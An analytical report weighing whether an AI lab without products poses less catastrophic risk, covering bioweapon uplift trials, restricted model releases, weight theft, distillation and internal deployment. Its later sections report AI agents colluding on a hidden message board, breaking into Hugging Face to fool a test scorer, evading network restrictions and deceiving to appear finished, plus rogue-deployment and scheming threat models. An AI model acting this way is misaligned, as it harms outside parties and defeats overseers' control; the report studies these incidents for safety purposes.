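These attackers could not have opened an account with a lab that ships no products. They would have had to steal its model or use someone else's, which would probably have been easier.

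### How much a model helps with biology

Biological weapons are a more plausible route to mass casualties than espionage, and the evidence on them depends heavily on who the attacker is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease.

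The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. That difference is well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

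This result is only moderately reassuring about novices using 2025 models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could have overstated or understated how much AI would help in practice. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly as models and their users improve.

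In June 2026, Anthropic was concerned about a different kind of attacker. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it would materially improve their chances. Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model did not meet its next threshold, replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

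The strongest evidence for crossing that threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the sample was small, and every pair had the model, so there was no comparison group to check that estimate against.

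In a separate trial, closer to the real threat, five teams planned catastrophic biological attacks with the model's help. Every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found the model weak at producing new ideas and prone to overconfident plans. Anthropic couldn't test whether any of the designs would work in a laboratory. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for doing well on this same test, and their novices still struggled with laboratory work.

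These results suggest that access currently matters more for skilled teams than for lone amateurs. That weakens the case for the no-product lab, because skilled and well-funded attackers can get a model's abilities without being customers. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Withholding a model from sale protects best against attackers who can't do that. They include terrorist groups with some scientific training, for whom a few years of model improvements could make a large difference.

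### Selling to a few

Commercial labs have begun to withhold access to their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company decided in April against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this decision.

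The model went instead to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Anthropic says it has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare.

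OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It planned to release the model soon but initially limit the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name.

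These decisions are better evidence than a general statement of concern, because both companies gave up sales. They aren't proof, since a lab also gets publicity from announcing that its model is too powerful for the public. But it is hard to explain why a lab would bother to vet defenders if it thought open access made no difference.

A restricted release also keeps much of the safety benefit of having no product, because vetting about 50 organisations is far easier than vetting millions of people. Unlike a lab with no product, a lab that restricts access lets defenders use what it has built, and it can also make money. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), though it also committed up to $100 million in free usage.

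The arrangement may be hard to sustain. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, which gives it a reason to keep adding customers. Defenders also want more access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them face high refusal rates, and OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Astra was on hold. Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, then put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale nine weeks later.

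Anthropic argued that its safeguards had become strong enough for the general release. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, and found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request). But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

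### When withholding saves less

A no-product lab avoids customer risk only until its first release. If a commercial lab runs a 1% risk of catastrophe through its customers in each of four years, a no-product lab avoids about four percentage points of risk by staying closed for that time. That advantage disappears if its first release, in year five, carries four points more risk than the commercial lab's latest model. This could happen because the public would be using a very powerful system whose safeguards determined users had never tried to get around. Sutskever's idea of a gradual release would help, particularly if SSI began with a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did.

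The benefit of staying closed also depends on rivals, because an attacker who can't get an account at one lab can try the next. Suppose six labs have equally capable models, and a determined attacker has an independent 10% chance of defeating each lab's safeguards. If all six sell access, the attacker has a 47% chance of succeeding somewhere. If one stays closed, the chance falls to 41%, a reduction of six percentage points instead of the ten it would be if there were no other labs. If one of the others has published its weights, the attacker can use those, and the closed lab's restraint doesn't reduce the risk at all. But if the closed lab's model is well ahead of everyone else's, keeping it private denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The benefit therefore depends on the lab's lead over its rivals, which outsiders can't judge in SSI's case. It is still fair to say that the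 closed lab's own model isn't helping anyone's attack.

Staying closed also deprives defenders of a useful tool. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it argued that models criminals can misuse should still be released because the same abilities are crucial for defence. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Mythos Preview's record of finding software flaws gives it some support. A no-product lab with the same model could look for flaws privately and report them, but its plan doesn't commit it to doing so, and it would lack the knowledge that Anthropic's partners have of their own systems.

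Finally, a lab with no users has little immediate reason to build safeguards against misuse. A lack of safeguards matters least if the weights are stolen, because a thief can get round a commercial lab's safeguards as easily as someone who downloads published weights, and so ends up with much the same model from either lab. It matters more for misuse by the lab's own staff, and most of all on the day the lab releases a model. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch from February 2026 onwards, and a lab with no launches would have to get that practice some other way. It could hire outsiders to attack its safeguards, but a few testers would not match the variety of people who attack a public service.

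### The customers' share of the risk

None of these labs has quantified how much of its catastrophic risk comes through customers, but Anthropic's June 2026 assessment allows a rough ranking of the risks. Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible, and the risk from new kinds as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. Anthropic therefore seems to consider misuse a bigger danger than misalignment, though its weapons estimates cover people who steal the model as well as customers.

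METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts that testing a model before release can prevent serious harm from customers, and that a safety regime built around such testing makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. But it argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can also put the public at great risk. OpenAI's analysis of severe cyber risk partly supports this view. OpenAI names malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as the two main pathways, and notes that the second also applies during internal development.

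If all the risks are small, simple arithmetic shows how much this disagreement matters for the no-product lab. When customers account for half of a commercial lab's risk, the no-product lab poses less risk overall unless its risks from other sources are at least twice the commercial lab's. That threshold rises to five times if customers account for 80% of the commercial lab's risk, and falls to 1.25 times if they account for 20%.

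For a commercial lab with 2026 models, it seems plausible that around half of the catastrophic risk comes through customers, since the model still needs a skilled person to supply the intention and correct its mistakes. A much higher share is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, with no customer involved. The share would probably be lower for the superintelligence that SSI wants to build, because a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work would need much less human help to cause a catastrophe.

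## Theft of model weights

Thieves can steal a model's weights whether or not the lab ever sells access to the model. The risk begins when training ends, or slightly earlier, because developers save intermediate versions during training. This is one reason METR considers merely possessing a powerful model dangerous.

Using a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model of the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

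*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares a stolen model to one whose developer has published the weights, except that a thief has no reputation or business to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also redistribute the model at scale without its safeguards. If two labs have equally capable models, theft from either could therefore cause much the same harm, but one lab may be easier to steal from.

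### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this risk uses a scale from the RAND study, which sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 routes to the weights in nine groups, including ordinary hacking, stolen passwords, burglary, compromised suppliers and bribery. The experts estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Eight routes were probably feasible only for the top two classes, which consist mainly of states.

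RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres and security staff on call at all times |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
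| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for storing weights, and eight independent layers |

RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab's claim to have reached SL4 therefore shows which attackers it is preparing for, but doesn't guarantee that it can stop them.

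### Levels reached and known thefts

Frontier labs don't publish their RAND security levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The talk is undated, so the guess may not describe the labs now.

Developers' policies are better evidence of their security goals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's scaling policy, whose ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers. Much like RAND's SL3, the standard covered organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It also covered state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that devise new attacks for a particular victim. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect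 against theft by states, and in June 2026 it still considered such theft a real possibility for Mythos 5.

Other labs have promised less, and Bengio and colleagues found that some had made no public security commitments. They also reported research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Software and procedures could improve fairly quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Private companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

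In May 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* addressed SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, drawing on US government rules for secret facilities and for rooms that block radio signals. The standard can help a lab reach SL5, but it doesn't show that any lab has done so. Two months later, *AI Security Priorities* still described protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

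Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light since. However, RAND counted one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were leading at the time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so a lab that gave no outsiders access would have avoided leaks of this kind.

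The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Skilled intruders often go undetected for years. A lab that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and SB 53 doesn't require it to report the theft until someone is hurt.

### Copying a model through its answers

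When a lab has customers, rivals can copy some of its model's abilities without obtaining the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs legitimately distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also open accounts, collect the model's answers and train its own model on them.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing this to Claude, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy genuine customer could reach, so Anthropic would have had to look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a February 2026 letter that Chinese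 companies were getting round its access restrictions through intermediaries.

Accusations of model distillation grew over the year. In September, American security agencies said six China-based companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that labs may be able to stop direct collection fairly easily, but that stopping rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. A lab with no customers has no customer conversations for rivals to buy.

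It is less clear how much danger this copying creates. The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, which both have economic reasons to complain. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation and how much from the company's own work. But it argues that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices and tend to publish their weights, which could spread dangerous abilities to groups outside any government's control. If so, a terrorist whose request an American lab refused could instead download a model trained on that lab's answers.

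A no-product lab almost entirely avoids having its models copied through customer accounts, which is its clearest advantage in this area. But some foreign governments may have more reason to steal its weights. They can study a commercial lab's model by opening an account, whereas theft may be the only way to get at a no-product lab's model. Most people who copy models through accounts probably couldn't steal from a well-defended lab, but an intelligence service might be able to.

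### What a lab without customers can close off

RAND considered five settings where a lab might have to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, a public service, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. A lab with no products doesn't have the last two. It may need only one or two sets of weights in one or two places, while a commercial lab runs copies wherever it needs capacity.

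Most of the 38 routes RAND lists for stealing model weights don't depend on a lab having customers, and only three seem to require sending requests to the model. Burglars, bribed employees and compromised suppliers threaten labs with and without products. Counting routes probably understates the benefit of having no product, because a public service also adds software and suppliers that attackers can target.

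The larger benefit may be that a lab with no customers could isolate its weights more fully, by keeping them on a network with no outside connection or by allowing very little data to leave. RAND notes that a model on sale normally has to be available online at all times, which limits how far its developer can isolate it.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a commercial lab sends customers one terabyte of answers a day. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic would have the whole model in 200 days. If a no-product lab let only one gigabyte a day leave its network, even a thief who took over the entire connection would need almost five and a half years. Commercial labs can recover some of this protection by checking what their models send out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops a method meant to stretch a covert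 theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Some of RAND's experts called limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

A small staff helps too, but it is less of an advantage if larger labs restrict access to their weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. SSI, with about 50 employees, is close to that even if everyone has access. But a commercial lab with 5,000 employees doesn't need to give all of them access. If both labs limit access to 30 researchers, a spy has the same number of people to approach at each.

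### What a small lab may lack

SL2 calls for qualified security staff at all hours. Filling a single post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, allowing for holidays and illness, which is a lot for a company of SSI's size. SSI could easily afford contractors instead, but each one would be another outsider who knows something about its defences.

A lab that ships no products also faces less legal and commercial pressure to secure its weights. SB 53 normally doesn't require a lab without revenue to publish how it secures unreleased weights. The lab also has no corporate customers, who often want proof of a supplier's security before signing a contract. Investors could ask for the same proof, but SSI's backers haven't said publicly whether they did.

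The known facts about SSI's security mostly concern secrecy. Israel Hayom (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the offices. That detail came from one unnamed person. Other unnamed sources said SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. CTech reported that the Tel Aviv office had no sign and that many employees worked from home.

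These precautions make it harder for visitors to record conversations and for spies to find employees. They reveal little about how SSI stores its weights, and the company has published no security policy. Working from home could undo some of the benefit of the guarded office. RAND describes a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

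SSI also depends on other companies for computing. Until the Nvidia deal it had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, builds competing models. It had also invested in SSI, according to the single unnamed source in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Nothing suggests that Google misused its position, and many commercial labs rent computing too. RAND thinks organisations gain a good deal of basic protection just by using a modern cloud provider, so renting can even help a small lab. But the lab then also has to trust the provider's employees and equipment.

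Confidential computing can reduce that dependence, because the chip protects data even while processing it, so the machine's owner can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step for protecting weights, although the technology wasn't ready for routine use in 2024.

The Nvidia partnership gives information another way to leave SSI. Nvidia got a look at SSI's research before investing, and the two companies now plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, using SSI's ideas about where AI is heading. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Nvidia received any weights, but the arrangement shows that a lab without customers can still have partners who learn its secrets. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors and others with influence over a lab, since an attacker could use a stake in the company as leverage.

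### When weaker defences cancel the advantage

A smaller lab is safer from theft only if its defences don't get worse faster than the number of attempts falls. Suppose a lab faces *n* independent attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *q*. The chance of at least one theft is

*T* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The numbers below are invented.

| Lab | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of a theft that year |
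|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lab | 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% |
| No-product lab, equally well defended | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| No-product lab, weaker defences | 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| No-product lab, much weaker defences | 10 | 3% | 26.3% |

The no-product lab faces a quarter as many theft attempts as the lab with products, so it loses its advantage if each attempt is about four times as likely to succeed. If having no product prevented only 10 of the 40 attempts, the advantage would disappear at about 1.3 times the success rate.

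The table treats all attempts as equally dangerous, which understates the no-product lab's relative risk, because the attackers it avoids are probably the less capable ones. Suppose instead that opportunists make 38 of the 40 attempts on the commercial lab, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a state makes the other two, each with a 10% chance. The commercial lab's yearly risk of theft is then 22%. A no-product lab that faced only the state's two attempts would have a risk of 19%. If its weaker defences raised the state's chance from 10% to 12% per attempt, its risk would be 22.6%, slightly higher than the commercial lab's.

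The real numbers are unknown, but the second example seems closer to the truth for a lab with a valuable model. Having no product probably protects a lab from casual thieves, and it certainly makes copying through customer accounts much harder. If a determined state tries to steal the weights, the lab's security matters far more than whether it has customers.

### Whether obscurity still protects SSI

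Obscurity helps most against attackers looking for any easy victim, who are less likely to be drawn to a company with no sign on the door, no login page and few traces online. An attacker who already wants SSI's work can start from its famous founder and published office locations.

SSI's valuation gives such an attacker a reason to try. Investors reportedly valued it at $30 billion when it had about 20 employees, or about $1.5 billion per employee. Sutskever's reputation alone might have been enough to interest an intelligence service, but Nvidia's investment was a further sign that the research might be worth stealing.

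Secrecy about some details, such as who can access SSI's weights and where it keeps them, could still slow an attacker down. But from SL3 upwards, RAND advises labs to assume that attackers have unexpected access or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. A lab that follows this advice can't count such secrecy as a layer of defence.

For now, SSI's ideas may be worth more to a thief than its weights, since its largest training run still seems to be ahead. Ideas are also harder to guard. RAND concentrated on weights partly because a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief who took only the ideas would still have to pay for the training run and make it work, so the danger would arrive later than if they had stolen a finished model. That delay will shrink once SSI uses its new computers to train a model that a thief could steal.

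## Harm from models used only inside the lab

A model can harm people outside a lab even if only the lab's own staff use it. METR argued in January 2025 that this makes the usual practice of testing products before sale a poor fit for AI. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy makers check for choking hazards, and drug companies run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing before the first sale is early enough.

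A model may already have done damage by the time it fails a test just before release. Besides theft, METR worried about employees misusing a model and about agents pursuing goals nobody gave them. Such an agent might sabotage the lab's research, copy its own weights to computers the lab doesn't control, or persuade or pressure people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training. METR therefore wanted labs to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It compared frontier labs to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who have to take strict security measures long before anyone uses their work.

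This argument is strongest for a straight-shot lab. If such a lab tested models only before release, its staff could work with one untested model after another for years.

### Looser safeguards and wider access

Three months later, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a longer account of internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and broader permissions than the version a lab sells. The lab's staff, and sometimes its other AI systems, can use abilities that are unavailable outside the lab. The lab is also likely to give the model its most valuable work, especially AI research.

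Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a lab loses control of a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a lab unknowingly used such a system to do AI research or to replace its safety researchers, the system could build up access and computing power while appearing to do its job. The second is that the lab itself becomes too powerful. A company whose private AI greatly speeds up its own research might gain economic and political power without any government noticing in time, and Stix and colleagues think this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

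Neither danger requires a lab to have customers, but both depend on systems much more capable than those of 2025. Stix and colleagues also acknowledged that they knew little about how companies used AI internally, and they found no public evidence showing whether companies supervised their internal models carefully.

They also expected commercial labs to start holding back their best systems, because rivals can learn from anything on sale. Some systems might never be released. There are already signs of this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent gains in research speed are unreleased. Until a commercial lab releases its newest model, that model is in much the same position as any model at SSI.

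### Misuse by insiders

Stix and colleagues left deliberate misuse out of their study, but METR included it. An employee could use an internal model to attack computer systems or develop a weapon, for political or more practical reasons. The filters that stop customers from doing this might not apply to internal use.

A small lab has fewer people who might try to use its models to cause catastrophic harm. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 39% with 5,000 people and 0.5% with 50. A large lab can reduce its risk by limiting who can use the model, but this is harder than limiting who can copy the weights. Few engineers ever need to copy the weights, whereas most of the research staff may want to use the newest model every day.

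Having a small staff reduces the risk less if the person misusing the model runs the company. An executive at a large lab who wanted to use a model for blackmail or political manipulation would probably need many employees to cooperate, or at least to ignore it. A lab of 50 has fewer people who might refuse or call a journalist, and a capable enough model could do the work of those who refused. METR objected to this concentration of power itself, since most people would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a system.

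A board or an investor could restrain those individuals at either kind of lab. Customers probably couldn't, because they see only the version on sale. So far, the case that insider misuse is a catastrophic risk rests on argument. In the 2026 incidents described below, the models caused the trouble, and no employee intended harm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The larger of these incidents grew out of OpenAI's training runs. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a round of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. About 1,200 of them found a new message board that one agent had set up and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and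 datasets.

These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to redact their report. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data, so the true totals may be slightly higher.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some of its internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into another outside service and into OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

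The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had done it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack had no benefit for them. Many of the agents went ahead with it after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

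OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. The timeline below draws on the company's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
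| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service until it failed | It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
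| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | As a Hugging Face customer, it asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | It began stopping the tests, connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI made its role in the Hugging Face breach public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, and that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test.

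No paying customer of OpenAI helped cause the Hugging Face breach. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part while working on OpenAI's test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype.

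OpenAI's business did contribute indirectly. The company runs tests like ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and it switches off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. A lab that isn't preparing a release has less reason to do either. But the agents first exchanged messages during ordinary training, when one couldn't get a scientific file it needed for its task. OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded agents for cheating. A lab with no products could make the same mistake if it trains agents by rewarding success.

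A lab that ships no products may also give its models even harder tasks. The 898 ExploitGym problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that the agents became more reckless when they had a lot of time to work on a problem they couldn't solve. A lab that wants to build a superintelligence will presumably give its models many problems that nobody has solved.

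Having a commercial product might have helped. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial service would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI was judging its own guardrails after the event. But a lab with no customers may have no such guardrails to extend to its internal work.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

A single agent can also get out of control without help from others. On 20 July 2026, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a different problem. It involved a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group of employees had been using the model under supervision.

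In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, a task on which researchers compete publicly. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but the model followed the competition's instructions and posted it publicly. To do so, it spent about an hour getting around restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record entries cited it.

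In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring that covers whole tasks and not just single actions, and then restored access for a limited group. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged minor. The company had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since access resumed. The replay covered only a small set of cases, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

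The harm was trivial, and again no customer was involved. OpenAI had tested the model beforehand, but the tests were written for models that worked for shorter periods, and they missed this behaviour. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a lab should start with a few users and be ready to stop. A no-product lab could do the same with its own staff, though it would have fewer users doing a narrower range of work.

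By the end of September, Congress had heard testimony about AI agents getting out of control. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry. Painter is the president of METR, which had by then spent months studying how the largest labs use their own agents.

### METR's look inside four companies

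METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with that company which private facts could be published, and then wrote the public version.

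METR examined whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

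When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check, but they were noticeably worse at strategy and stealth.

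The Hugging Face attack four months later fits this picture fairly well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI began containing them within about a day of the decisive alert. But METR's reassurance depends on a company actively investigating, and for most of July OpenAI did not know there was anything to investigate. The agents moved freely through Hugging Face's systems for about two days and did not need to hide from OpenAI, because no one there was looking for them.

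METR was unusually open about the limits of its study. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies supervised its agents best, or whether having more customers made a difference.

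The study's design would suit a no-product lab, because METR assessed companies at a fixed time instead of waiting for them to release a model. SSI did not take part. Participation was voluntary, so a lab that prefers to work in private can decline.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies had appeared by 4 December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers only one company and one subject, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in public models. This fits METR's forecast,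 although more capable agents are not necessarily worse behaved.

### Whether a lab of 50 would do better

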